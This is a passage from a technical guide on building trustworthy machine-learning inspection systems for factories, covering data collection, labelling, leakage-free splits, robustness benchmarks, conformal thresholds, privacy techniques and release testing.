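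The overall miss rate is even less informative here than for parts, since the same people bear the risk every day. If the camera misses a wheelchair user on 10% of approaches, and that person approaches the robot ten times an hour, it will miss them about once an hour, however well it detects everyone else. The collection plan should cover height, posture, clothing, skin tone in dim light, mobility aids and carried loads, and include visitors and the night shift. The evidence is the number of different people in each group and, from testing, each group's miss rate.

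Deleting sensitive attributes doesn't make the data fair. In the worker-rating case, the shift still revealed gender, and the company had lost the easiest way to check whether the ratings disadvantaged women. It is better to keep such attributes in a separate table that only the people who test for bias can access, if the law allows it. The AI Act permits the use of particularly sensitive data for this purpose only where "strictly necessary", and Davenport wonders how to turn that phrase into a standard.

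As ETUC describes it, the draft bias standard covers bias from the data and from the design of the algorithm, but only bias that the provider or user of the system did not intend.

Images of identifiable workers are personal data under EU law. The plant should first try to avoid recording them, by pointing the inspection camera downwards or cropping the view before storage. If it needs people in the picture, it has to tell them what the images are for, restrict access and set a deletion date. Workers' consent is a weak legal basis because employees can't easily refuse their employer, so the plant should work with its data protection officer to find another and consult workers' representatives.

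Replacing names with numbers is only pseudonymisation, because anyone with the key can reverse it. Anonymisation means that nobody can reasonably identify the person again, which is hard to achieve in a factory. If only three people work the night shift, the time and place of an image may identify someone whose face is blurred. Blurring can also spoil the training data. If every person in the training images has a blurred face, the model may rely on the blur, which is absent from live images. The developers should check for this by testing the model on unblurred images of people who agreed to take part.

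Data protection law requires the manufacturer to delete personal data that it no longer needs, but after an accident it may have to produce the images on which it tested the robot camera years before. Paid participants from outside the plant who agree in writing to long storage are therefore a good source for the test set. Federated learning and differential privacy can reduce the exposure of personal data during training, but they don't determine what the plant may photograph.

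### Synthetic defects

When real defects are too rare, developers can make artificial ones by scratching good parts by hand, pasting pictures of cracks onto images of good parts, rendering parts from design drawings, or producing new images with a generative model. These methods give exact labels quickly, but the artificial defects can differ from real ones in ways that are hard to see.

Research on rolling bearings suggests that even physical damage may not be realistic enough if it is inflicted deliberately. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) study how to detect bearing faults from vibration. One of their datasets, from Paderborn University, contains bearings that researchers damaged deliberately and others that wore out in accelerated lifetime tests. Its creators had found that models trained on the deliberate damage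 performed poorly on the natural wear, so Vieira and colleagues left out the deliberately damaged bearings.

A crack pasted into a camera image may have a faint edge where the two images meet, and the model can learn to detect that edge instead of the crack. Developers can check for this by pasting a patch of undamaged metal onto an image of a good part in the same way. If the model rejects the part, it is reacting to the pasting. Developers should also train one model with the synthetic images and one without, and compare them on real defects. The final test set should contain only unaltered images of real parts, because a model that finds 98% of artificial cracks may find a smaller share of real ones.

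Synthetic data also adds less variety than one might expect from the number of images. Two thousand images made from 40 real cracks still show only 40 crack shapes, though against more backgrounds.

### Labels and disagreement

A labelling guide has to define "scratched" so that two people apply it the same way, for example as a mark longer than 3 millimetres or deep enough to catch a fingernail. To test the guide, two inspectors label the same parts without seeing each other's labels. Here are invented results for 1,000 parts from the line.

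| | Inspector B: defective | Inspector B: good |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector A: defective** | 6 | 4 |
| **Inspector A: good** | 8 | 982 |

The inspectors agree on 988 parts, or 98.8%. Most of that agreement says little, because two people who called nearly everything good would agree almost as often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each inspector gave the same number of "defective" labels at random. Inspector A calls 1.0% of the parts defective and B calls 1.4% defective, so

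*p*ₑ = 0.010 × 0.014 + 0.990 × 0.986 = 0.9763

κ = (0.9880 − 0.9763) / (1 − 0.9763) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With a kappa of 0.49, the labels aren't good enough for a 2% limit. The inspectors agreed on only six of the 18 parts that at least one of them called defective.

Kappa also depends on the mix of parts. Suppose the same inspectors label 200 parts, about half of them defective. Both call 84 defective and 96 good, and they disagree on 20. Their raw agreement falls to 90%, but kappa rises to 0.80. A contract that requires "kappa above 0.7" without specifying the mix of parts is therefore easy to satisfy by choosing which parts to label.

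Neither figure shows which inspector is right, and both may overlook the same crack. Disputed parts should go to a third person with a microscope, or the plant can cut a few open. Brintrup and colleagues describe a different project, in which paid internet workers labelled supply relationships in online texts and frequently disagreed. The team gave the more complex sentences to several experts and used majority votes. Simple voting treats every label as equally reliable, but people make more mistakes when they are unsure. It is therefore worth letting inspectors record their confidence or answer "unclear".

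Labelling errors limit what any later test can show. If 3 of every 100 parts labelled "defective" are actually good, a perfect camera will accept those three, and its measured escape rate will be 3%, above its 2% limit. Software that suggests labels can speed up the work, but inspectors may confirm the suggestions without checking them, so the agreement test should use parts that they label without help.

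Maintenance records create a different problem because technicians write them to close a job rather than to train a model. "Replaced bearing" may mean that the bearing failed, was due for replacement or was changed because the technician was already working on the machine. The recorded date is often the day of the repair, but the fault may have begun weeks earlier. Before using these records as labels, developers should review a few dozen with the technicians and keep "replaced, condition unknown" as a separate category. For future replacements, a photograph of the removed part and a one-line note on its condition are more useful than years of vague entries.

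### Cleaning

Cleaning removes or repairs data that would mislead the model. It does harm when it removes all unusual data, because data from defective parts also looks unusual.

A common filter deletes values more than three standard deviations from the average. If the dark area in images of good parts follows a bell curve, the filter removes about 27 of the 9,900 good parts a day, which is harmless. But a missing hole changes the dark area far more than normal variation does, so the filter may remove nearly every part with that defect. The model then never learns about missing holes, and the test results still look excellent because the filter removed such parts from the test set too.

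Li and colleagues recommend using anomaly detection during data preparation. But many inspection models are themselves anomaly detectors, so cleaning their training data this way can remove the anomalies the finished product is supposed to find.

A safer rule is to delete an image only when someone can name a fault in the measurement, such as a lamp that was off. An extreme value is only a reason to check the image. Suspicious images should go into a separate folder for an inspector to review. The log should record the number of removals by class, because a filter that removes 0.3% of the good parts and 40% of the defective ones must not be used.

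Visiting the machine can be more effective than any filter. The falling particle counts from the train engine described earlier made sense only after a team member travelled with the train and found the oil leak. Filling the gap with plausible values would have hidden the leak.

### Provenance and changing sensors

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what was done to it. Brintrup and colleagues recommend PROV-O, a provenance vocabulary from the web standards body W3C, as a foundation. Its main elements are entities, activities and agents. For the camera, an image is an entity, cropping or labelling it is an activity, and the inspector or company responsible is an agent. Brintrup and colleagues add that much of the work on provenance is still conceptual. A plant can get most of the benefit from a table that lists each image's time, part serial number, batch, tool, camera,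 software version and labeller.

Such a table is especially useful after someone replaces a sensor. For example, engineers might fit a new camera in March that makes slightly brighter images, and the team might start collecting defective parts in April but take most of its good parts from the archive. Brightness would then separate the two classes almost perfectly, and the model could score well without using any information about the metal itself. If the table includes the camera's serial number, anyone can see within minutes that each camera supplied mostly one class.

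Engineers should photograph the same parts with both the old and new cameras before removing the old one. For vibration or temperature sensors, they should store the raw readings with the calibration values and dates, because they cannot undo a later mistake if they have overwritten the old readings with corrected ones.

Provenance also helps companies recover from data poisoning. In one case from Brintrup and colleagues, attackers feed bad data to a vision system that counts parts between production steps. The company notices only when its inventory software orders parts that are already in stock. A provenance record lets the company find and remove all data from the same account or device as the bad data, though it doesn't stop the attack itself.

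### Splitting and leakage

Developers divide the data into a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for choosing its settings and a test set for the final check. If they split images at random, nearly identical ones can end up in both the training and test sets. This is a form of data leakage, and it makes the model look better in testing than it is.

Vieira and colleagues measured the effect with bearing data. They trained a neural network to recognise faults from raw vibration, then changed only the test recordings. The scores below are average AUROCs. AUROC is the chance that the network gives a recording with a certain fault a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 50%. The second dataset, from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU), is the most widely used in the field.

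| Test recordings | Paderborn | CWRU |
|---|---|---|
| Bearings that the network had never seen | 54% | 63% |
| Training bearings under a different load or speed | 87% | 100% |
| Training bearings, repeat recordings under the same conditions | 99% | – |
| Held-back final part of the training recordings | 99% | 100% |

The network did barely better than chance on Paderborn's unseen bearings, although it would have looked almost perfect in a test on repeat recordings. It had largely learned to recognise individual bearings, which was enough to give the right answer because each bearing had only one condition. That ability doesn't help in a plant, where maintenance staff keep fitting new bearings.

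Earlier comparisons had shown similar drops, but a strict split also leaves fewer bearings for training, which alone could have lowered the scores. Testing the same trained network on both kinds of recordings rules out that explanation. With tuned settings and a more suitable form of the vibration signal, the network improved on the 54%, reaching 80% on unseen Paderborn bearings. A few other teams, including the dataset's creators, report far better results with what appear to be strict splits, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce them.

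The problem is common in published work. In one review of 18 papers from 2025, eight split the recordings at random, nine split them by operating condition and one did not explain its method. Nearly all reported scores above 97%. A buyer who sees such a figure should ask whether the test used different physical bearings from those used in training.

More recordings of the same bearings don't solve the problem. When the team spread the same total amount of training over more bearings, the results on unseen bearings improved. The same probably applies to the camera, where pictures of 100 different scratches should help more than 1,000 pictures of the same ten.

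#### The split for the camera

The inspection camera's equivalent of a bearing is a tool or a batch. A chipped cutting tool can leave the same scratch on hundreds of parts, and parts from one batch of steel share the same sheen. The split should therefore keep each tool and batch on one side, and test on later dates because the camera will always work on parts made after its training. If the line has used 12 tools, the split could look like this:

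| Set | Tools | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1–8 | January to June |
| Validation | 9–10 | July |
| Test | 11–12 | September |

The team drops any batch that would fall into two sets. The September images from tools 1–8 make a useful extra test. If the camera does well on these images but badly on images from tools 11 and 12, it has probably learned the marks of particular tools. If it does badly on both, something on the line may have changed since June.

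A clean split isn't always possible. If every batch passes through all 12 tools, the data can't be split by both batch and tool, so the team has to decide which matters more. A plant that changes tools monthly should hold out tools. If nobody recorded which bearing was in which machine, Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting by sensor location instead.

Smaller steps can also cause leakage. The team must split the data before it makes rotated or synthetic copies, or versions of one scratch may end up in both the training and test sets. It must use only the training set to calculate the averages for scaling images. If developers try 20 models on the test set and report the best, they have used the test set to choose the model.

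No way of splitting the data into training, validation and test sets can correct a flaw present in all of it. If the quality laboratory photographs defective parts on a bench and the line camera photographs the good ones, a model can use the background to tell them apart in all three sets. The only remedy is to photograph both kinds of part in the same place and the same way.

### Freezing a version

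Before training starts, the team freezes the dataset and gives it a version number. The team also records a checksum, a short code calculated from the files, to check later whether anyone has changed them. The record should also include the labelling guide, the cleaning log, the splitting rule, known gaps such as "only 12 cracked type C parts", and the name of the person who approved the version.

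Corrections go into a new version of the dataset. If an inspector finds 15 wrong labels in version 1.0, the team creates version 1.1 and records which models used each version. If a worker asks for their images to be deleted, the team also creates a new version, and the plant has to remove the images from the old one as well. The plant can then no longer reproduce the old results exactly, and the team should record why.

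Storing every image is expensive. At 5 megabytes per image, 10,000 parts a day produce 50 gigabytes, or about 18 terabytes a year. The plant could instead store images of every rejected part and a random 1% of the accepted ones, about 300 images or 1.5 gigabytes a day. Without the random sample, the next version of the dataset would contain none of the defects that the camera missed, which are the most important ones for training.

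## Designing the algorithm

Once the team has frozen the dataset, developers choose a type of model and train it. Li and colleagues divide the work at this stage into robustness to attack, explainability, generalisation, fairness and privacy. A camera system on a production line should also flag unfamiliar images and report a confidence level with each result. All of these measures have drawbacks, and few plants need every one.

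| Design choice | Main cost | When it suits a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Simple or physics-constrained model | Can miss patterns that nobody wrote down | Little data, or a process that engineers understand well |
| Training for robustness | Longer training, sometimes lower accuracy in normal conditions | Conditions vary in ways that the team can list in advance |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | More manual inspection | Almost always |
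| Uncertainty estimates | Labelled parts set aside for calibration | Someone can deal with the doubtful cases |
| Explanations | Inspectors' time, and sometimes computing time | A person acts on each output |
| Federated learning and differential privacy | Lower accuracy and a more complicated set-up | Sites can't share their data, or the data show people |

### Simple, physics-constrained and deep models

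Software can detect a missing hole without a neural network by counting the dark pixels where the drawing shows the hole and rejecting the part if there are too few. An engineer can read that rule, test it at its threshold and explain every rejection. Scratches vary too much for such a rule, so developers would train a network to find them. The camera can run both, but their combined false rejects have to stay within the 1% limit.

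People can in principle follow models such as linear regression and decision trees, but Li and colleagues caution that a very large tree can be as incomprehensible as a neural network.

Physical knowledge can also go into the training itself. Lee and colleagues note that purely data-driven models have trouble representing the complex physics behind many manufacturing processes. Suppose a plant wants to predict the temperature *T* of a furnace from its heating power *P*. If *C* is the heat capacity and *k* the rate of heat loss, the energy balance is

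*C* d*T*/d*t* = *P* − *k*(*T* − *T*room)

Developers can train a network to minimise

mean(*T*pred − *T*measured)² + λ · mean(*C* d*T*pred/d*t* − *P* + *k*(*T*pred − *T*room))²

The first term penalises wrong temperatures. The second penalises predictions that violate the energy balance, even at power settings for which the plant has no measurements, so the model needs less data. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts. Because this term is only a penalty, the network can still violate the balance slightly. The penalty also makes predictions worse when the equation is wrong. For example, if the furnace door leaks, the real heat loss exceeds *k*, and a large λ pulls the predictions towards a temperature that the furnace never reaches.

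Newer and more complicated models aren't reliably better. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni et al., 2025), a study from the car supplier Valeo and the chip maker Intel, compared eight defect detectors on eight datasets. Two recent methods with excellent scores on MVTec AD, the benchmark in the resizing experiment, often did worse on other datasets than older methods such as PatchCore.

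Training on real defects helped only slightly on VAD, a dataset with more than 20 kinds of real defect in one product. Two methods trained with 1,000 defective images reached AUROCs of 88.6% and 89.0%, where guessing would give 50%. PatchCore reached 88.0% without training on any defective images. A modest validation set made more difference. Using one to decide when to stop training cut SimpleNet's training from 160 passes through the data to 12 and raised its AUROC from 68.4% to 82.5%.

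### Training for robustness

Adversarial training prepares a model for the worst small change to each image. With image *x*, correct label *y*, model *f* and a change δ no larger than ε, developers look for the model that minimises the average of

max‖δ‖≤ε Loss(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*)

Adversarial training searches for the change to each image that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to withstand it. This search makes training several times slower. According to Li and colleagues, the method protects against the kind of attack used in training but leaves the model vulnerable to others. Certified methods, which add a mathematical proof of robustness, mostly cover only images close to the training data.

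An inspection camera seldom needs a defence against digitally altered images, because someone who can alter images inside its computer could probably switch off the reject arm too. The plant should secure the computer first. A weak lamp is a much more likely problem, and developers usually prepare for it with augmentation, which means training on altered copies of real images. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer et al., 2026), for example, multiplies the normalised pixel values by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. The camera's permitted range of 800 to 1,200 lux also extends 20% either side of its midpoint, but a real lamp changes shadows and glare as well, which multiplication can't imitate. The developers should therefore test the model on photographs taken at 800 and 1,200 lux.

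### What the inspection benchmarks show

By 2025, the best methods on MVTec AD differed by less than a percentage point. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced a harder successor with eight scenarios and more than 8,000 images. It includes transparent and overlapping objects, good parts that vary a lot, and extremely small defects. The training images show only defect-free objects. One hidden test set uses the regular lighting, and another shows the same scenes under varied lighting. MVTec, the machine-vision company that hosts the dataset, keeps the answers on its own server, so developers can't tune their methods to them. It also forbids commercial use of the data.

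The best scores found for 2026 come from the May paper by Roming and colleagues. They are pixel-level F1 scores, which measure how well the area a method marks matches the real defect.

| Method | Regular lighting | Varied lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| ISVL, the best of the 2025 challenge entries | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD | 57.4% | 54.4% |

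Changed lighting lowers the better methods' scores by only two or three points, but it halves EfficientAD's score. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that another method, MSFlow, lost 51.1% of its score on a related measure. Shiny metal remains difficult even for SuperADD, which scored about 56% on sheet metal in both kinds of lighting. On cans, it scored 11.6% in regular lighting and 0.4% in varied lighting.

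In November, *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) retested a method that several strong challenge entries had built on. The method's whole-image AUROC was 99.7% on MVTec AD and 63.4% on MVTec AD 2. Lighting explains little of this drop, because the method reached only 68.2% on the regularly lit images in MVTec AD 2. Underexposure lowered the score by another four points, and overexposure made almost no difference. Most of the drop must therefore come from harder objects and defects.

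In the retest, the method missed about a third of the smallest defects at a typical threshold, even on the easier dataset. Halving the image resolution made it 3.4 times faster but less precise at locating defects. The plant has no reason to accept that loss on its slow line, where the camera has more than eight seconds per part and the method needs 0.04 seconds.

#### What the scores mean for false rejects

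AUROC doesn't show how many good parts a plant would have to re-inspect. Baitieva and colleagues therefore also report a figure from industry, the share of good parts that a method accepts when it misses 2% of the defective ones. The invented camera has the same 2% escape limit and accepts 99% of its good parts at that setting.

None of the tested methods came close. The best one accepted 82.8% of good parts on a dataset of metal parts, which would mean about 1,700 false rejects a day on the example line instead of 99. On VAD, PatchCore accepted only 16.5% of good parts, despite its AUROC of 88.0%. These tests used small images of 256 by 256 pixels. Doubling the width and height raised PatchCore's average on twelve product categories from 40.9% to 60.0%, but lowered the score of another method, RD4AD. A buyer should ask for this acceptance rate, measured on the plant's own parts, before looking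 at any AUROC.

#### Real and simulated changes

Tests with simulated disturbances can overstate or understate a model's robustness. When Baitieva and colleagues added noise, blur, shadows and distortions to test images, RD4AD's AUROC fell from 90.7% to 48.6%, which is no better than guessing. On photographs of engine blades with real changes in background, lighting and camera angle, it lost less than four points. Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer (2025) argue in *Robust AD* that simulated changes often miss the complexity of real ones. They use real changes in their benchmark and report the relative drop in performance, which is also a good format for a supplier's test report.

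A supplier can also make its model look better than it is by training on the same disturbances that a benchmark uses, as *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) warns. The effect of the background is worth testing separately. When *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds in MVTec AD with random textures, popular methods lost between 1.7 and 16 points.

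#### Repairing a detector with a few good parts

A detector such as PatchCore cuts images of good parts into small patches and stores a numerical description of each, called its features. It scores a new patch by how far its features are from the closest stored ones. Changing the lamp increases this distance for every patch, so good parts look defective. This can happen because the features no longer distinguish defects from good metal, or because they still do but the stored examples are out of date.

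*Renormaly* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by keeping the network unchanged and replacing only the stored examples, using 16 good images from the new conditions. This recovered a median of 93% to 99% of the lost AUROC across four networks. The original detector also received 16 extra images from the old conditions, so the gain did not come simply from having more data.

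In *SPARC*, Han, Chu and colleagues (2026) used eight good images to estimate how the new conditions vary and removed that variation from the features. This raised PatchCore's AUROC on MVTec AD 2 from 68.7% to 83.6%. On two datasets without a deliberate change in conditions, the effects across methods were small and mixed, so a plant should use such a correction after a known change, not routinely.

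An inspector can check 16 parts in about half an hour, at two minutes each, which is far less time than it takes to collect a new training set. This check is necessary because the camera will learn to accept a scratch if one of the 16 parts has it. The repair can't recover information missing from the image, such as a crack hidden by glare. The plant also needs defective parts to measure the escape rate, so the 16 good ones can't be used for that.

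### Recognising unfamiliar images

An inspection camera should send a part to an inspector when the image lies outside the camera's operating domain. A common method compares the image's features with those of the training images and marks the image as "unknown" if the distance is too large. But defects are also unusual, so a single distance score can't distinguish a defective part from a faulty lamp.

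Cao and colleagues distinguish defects from unfamiliar conditions by how much of the image each affects. New lighting affects nearly every patch of an image, while a defect affects only the patches it covers. If the software divides an image into 784 patches and a scratch covers ten, the scratch dominates the highest 1% of the patches' anomaly scores but barely moves the median. A dim lamp raises both the highest scores and the median. The software can therefore use the highest scores to find defects and the median to find unfamiliar conditions.

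This check misses dirt on the lens because the dirt covers only a few patches. But the dirt stays in the same place, so the software can raise an alarm when several parts in a row seem to have the same defect in the same spot.

*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) states that it is often unrealistic to expect one threshold to separate familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly. The plant's safe-fallback requirement therefore has two limits, one for images from outside the domain and one for images from inside it. Direct measurement is better where possible. A light sensor, for example, costs little and doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

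### Uncertainty estimates and conformal prediction

Developers can estimate uncertainty by training several models with different random starting points and comparing their predictions. If five models' predictions differ for a part, an inspector should check it. Five models need five times as much computing as one, which is feasible on this production line. But all five are trained on the same data, so they may all accept a cracked part with high confidence if the data didn't include that kind of crack.

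Unlike such estimates, conformal prediction comes with a guarantee, and it works with any model that gives each part a score. The plant could use it as follows to choose a threshold that misses at most 2% of defective parts.

1. The team collects 499 defective parts that played no role in training. The model scores each one, with higher scores for more suspicious parts.
2. It orders the scores from highest to lowest.
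3. It calculates a position *k* from the number of parts *n* and the permitted miss rate α: *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈500 × 0.98⌉ = 490. The brackets mean "round up".
4. The 490th score becomes the threshold, and the camera rejects every part that scores at least that much.

The proof starts by adding one new defective part to the 499. If all 500 come from the same conditions, the new part is equally likely to take any of the 500 places in the order (ignoring ties). The camera misses it only if it lands in one of the last ten places, and the chance of that is 10/500, or 2%.

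A new defective part is guaranteed at least a 98% chance of rejection if the calibration parts and the new part are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 500 parts is equally likely.

The 98% is an average over all the sets of 499 parts that the team might have collected, so a particular set can give a lower figure. If the parts are independent, the long-run miss rate for the chosen threshold has a 95% chance of lying between about 1.0% and 3.4%, and a 46% chance of being above 2%. A plant that wants more certainty can use the 495th score instead, which gives about 97% confidence that the miss rate is at most 2% but rejects more good parts.

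The guarantee also doesn't limit how many good parts the model rejects. A model that assigned random scores would satisfy it by rejecting about 98% of all parts. The guarantee holds for each part type only if the team calibrates each type separately. A 2% limit then requires at least 49 defective parts per type. With only 12, the lowest miss rate the team can guarantee is 1 in 13, or 7.7%.

#### When conditions shift

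Suppose the threshold is 0.40, and 35 of the 499 calibration parts scored below 0.45. A lamp then weakens and lowers the score of every defective part by 0.05. Parts that would have scored below 0.45 now fall below the threshold, so the camera misses about 7% of defective parts (35 in 499), or seven a day instead of two. The proof no longer applies because new defective parts are now more likely to rank near the bottom of the calibration scores. The calculation does not account for this change, so the threshold stays at 0.40.

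A new kind of defect can break the guarantee even under perfect lighting, but a higher defect rate alone does not break it as long as the defects look the same as before.

The guarantee can also be false from the start. If the team takes all 499 parts from the reject bin, the sample will include only defects that the present camera already catches. The hardest ones will be missing, so the threshold will be too high. Parts from a single chipped tool cause a similar problem because they are nearly identical.

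### Do explanations help inspectors?

For an inspection image, the usual explanation is a heatmap that colours the areas responsible for the score. A detector like PatchCore produces this map as part of its calculation, because it computes the score from the distances of the patches. Other networks need a separate method. One such method covers each patch in turn, runs the model again and records how much the score changes. With 784 patches at 0.04 seconds each, this takes about 31 seconds. That is too slow to do for every part on the line, but only 197 parts a day need an explanation, or about one every seven minutes.

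*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a controlled study that supports the claim that heatmaps improve decisions. Electronics factory workers who knew the work made 9,600 assessments of whether products had defects. Some used an AI that explained its assessments with heatmaps, and others used one that gave no explanation. The median error rate with heatmaps was a fifth of the rate without them. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select a favourable result afterwards.

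This is good evidence for one task, but it doesn't show that every explanation helps or that inspectors notice when a heatmap points to the wrong place. The best method on MVTec AD 2 matches the real defect area with an F1 score of only 57%, so heatmaps will often mark the wrong area on difficult parts. An inspector who looks only at the coloured area may pass a defective part.

The gain would also be limited on the example line, where inspectors see only the rejected parts. A heatmap can help them recognize some of the 99 good parts among the rejects, but nobody inspects the two defective parts that the camera accepts. The plant could run its own trial by showing heatmaps for a random half of the rejects. The trial would cover nearly 4,000 parts in 20 working days, and checking a sample from each half under a microscope would show whether the heatmaps improved the inspectors' decisions.

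Heatmaps also help developers find faults in the model. If the coloured area often lies on the conveyor instead of the part, the model has learned something irrelevant, even if its test results are good.

### Training across sites without sharing data

Three plants may each have too few cracked parts to train a good model. If they belong to the same company and the images show only metal, they should simply pool them. Federated learning is for cases where contracts, competition or export rules prevent this. It works in rounds:

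1. A central server sends the current model to every plant.
2. Each plant trains it on its own images.
3. The plants return the changed model parameters and keep the images.
4. The server averages the parameters, usually weighted by the number of images, and starts the next round.

With 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 images, the plants have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so a defect that occurs only at the smallest plant has little influence. A mislabelled or poisoned set at one site is also harder to find because nobody can look at all the data together. The parameters may also reveal something about the images used to train them. The plants can use secure multi-party computation, which Li and colleagues list alongside federated learning, to give the server access only to the combined result.

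Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record from the result. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set of results *S*,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*)

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, including a record can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. With ε = 5, the factor is about 148, which gives little protection. A supplier's claim of differential privacy therefore means very little unless the supplier states ε.

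Differential privacy is simplest to apply to a count. Suppose a plant publishes how many workers on each shift report back pain. Adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε makes the count private, and with ε = 0.5 the average error is two people. An error that size hardly matters for a shift of 300 but makes the figure useless for a night shift of three. In model training, the software limits how far each image can move the parameters, then adds noise.

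Differential privacy makes rare defects harder to learn because it deliberately hides the influence of individual images, and the 12 cracked type C parts account for only a few images. The team must also decide what counts as a record. If one worker appears in 500 images and the method protects single images with ε = 0.1, the guarantee for the worker weakens to ε = 50, which is worthless. A model trained on workers' movements might need this protection, but one trained only on images of metal parts does not.

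### When the dimensions conflict

Li and colleagues warn that improving each dimension of trustworthiness separately doesn't necessarily make a system more trustworthy. They cite some research that links robustness against small changes to better results on new data, and other work that finds adversarial training lowers ordinary test accuracy. Baitieva and colleagues give an example from inspection, where PatchCore's use of its network's middle layers makes it less sensitive to changed conditions but worse at finding small defects.

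Privacy can conflict with explanation. When the camera stops the robot, the system could show the most similar training images, which would help an engineer find out why it reacted to a trolley. But those images may show identifiable colleagues. The plant could restrict access to the images to engineers who investigate faults, or use only pictures of the paid participants.

Measurements and a written requirement can often settle such conflicts where general rules can't. Suppose model A misses 1.5% of defective parts in normal light and 6% in dim light (800 lux), while model B misses 1.9% and 2.7%. If the light is dim for a tenth of the time, their average miss rates are almost identical, at 1.95% and 1.98%. But only model B meets the requirement that the miss rate stay below 3% even at the extremes of the operating domain. A short record of the decision keeps the reasons available to whoever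 has to change the system later.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Options | Models A and B |
| Evidence | Miss rates in normal and dim light, from the validation set |
| Deciding requirement | Escapes below 3% at every corner of the operating domain |
| Choice and its price | Model B, with 0.4 more escapes on a day of normal light |
| Decided by | Quality manager, with the date |
| Reason to reconsider | A new housing keeps the light above 1,000 lux |

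People most often omit the entry on what the chosen model does worse. Without that entry, a later engineer who sees that Model A performed better in normal light may switch back to it.

### Buying a general-purpose model

A plant may buy access to a general-purpose model instead of training its own. It could show the model a photograph of a part and ask whether the part is defective, or let maintenance staff ask it about machines. Models that need few or no training images are attractive to a plant with many products. *Real-IAD Variety* reports that such models maintained their performance as the number of product categories grew from 30 to 160, while other models lost 10% to 20% of theirs.

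A robust model can still perform poorly. Han and colleagues tested two versions of AnomalyCLIP, which adapts a general image-and-text model to find defects, and measured AUROCs of 52.5% and 58.3% on MVTec AD 2. Today's largest models are far more capable than the one AnomalyCLIP adapts, so the plant has to test the model it intends to buy.

The buyer can't inspect the training data. Public benchmarks may have been among them, in which case a high score on MVTec AD proves little. The plant's own unpublished images make a better test. Several framework requirements are still within the buyer's reach:

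| Requirement | Can the buyer meet it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | Yes, for one version | Test the model on the plant's own parts, including in dim light |
| Quality and provenance of training data | No | Ask for the supplier's documentation, and record the plant's own examples and instructions |
| Reproducibility | Partly | Fix the version by contract and store every input and output |
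| Explainability | Partly | Have the model mark the defect and check the mark, since a written reason may not reflect how it reached the answer |
| Privacy | Mostly | Crop out people and forbid the supplier to keep or train on the images |
| Oversight, fallback and accountability | Yes | These depend on the plant's own organisation |

A new version of the supplier's model can invalidate all the test results. Conformal prediction works without knowledge of the model's internals, as long as the model gives usable scores, but the threshold applies to only one version. If the plant keeps the 499 raw calibration images, it can recalculate the threshold whenever the supplier changes the model. The contract should require notice before a change and a period in which both versions are available. A model that the plant can download and run on its own computer avoids the problem, because nobody else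 can update it.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, found in October and November 2026 that models also differ widely in how often they guess. The firm measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. If this rate is 50% for one model and 10% for another, then for every 100 maintenance questions that they can't answer correctly, the first would give 50 wrong answers that a technician might act on, and the second 10. A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows more. The test covers factual knowledge, not images or a particular plant's machines.

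The plant can measure for itself how often a model guesses. *RobustMAD* (2026), a benchmark for small models that work as inspection assistants, includes unanswerable questions and repeats all its questions with blurred and dark images. The plant could do the same with 50 questions of its own, such as one asking for the tightening torque of a bolt that the machine doesn't have.

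## Testing the system and making the case for release

The plant and the supplier now have to test whether the trained model meets the requirements in the table. In ordinary software, a wrong answer, such as sorting 7 before 5, points to a bug that a programmer can find and correct. An AI system can work as designed and still get some answers wrong, so engineers measure the proportion it gets right, as Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The tester can therefore learn very little about the camera from a single escape, and has to estimate a rate and know which conditions it holds for.

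### From held-out data to the target hardware

Testing begins with held-out data. AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning, uses three datasets. Developers build the model on the first and use the second to choose between finished candidates. The third, the verification data, is used only on the model they want to release and must stay independent of development. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), who set out the method in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, insist on this independence to prevent data leakage. The plant can easily arrange it by locking away a set of defective parts that the supplier doesn't see until the acceptance test.

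Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, points out that held-out data won't reveal a gap that runs through all the data. The next check is therefore coverage of the operating domain. The camera has to deal with three part types and three kinds of defect, in dim and bright light, with a clean and a dirty lens, on a slow and a fast belt, which makes 72 combinations. The six conditions in Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign detector example (rain, fog, glare and so on) make 1,728. When there are too many combinations to cover, testers often make sure that every pair of conditions occurs together at least once. This takes far fewer tests but can miss a fault that only appears with dim light, a dirty lens and a fast belt together.

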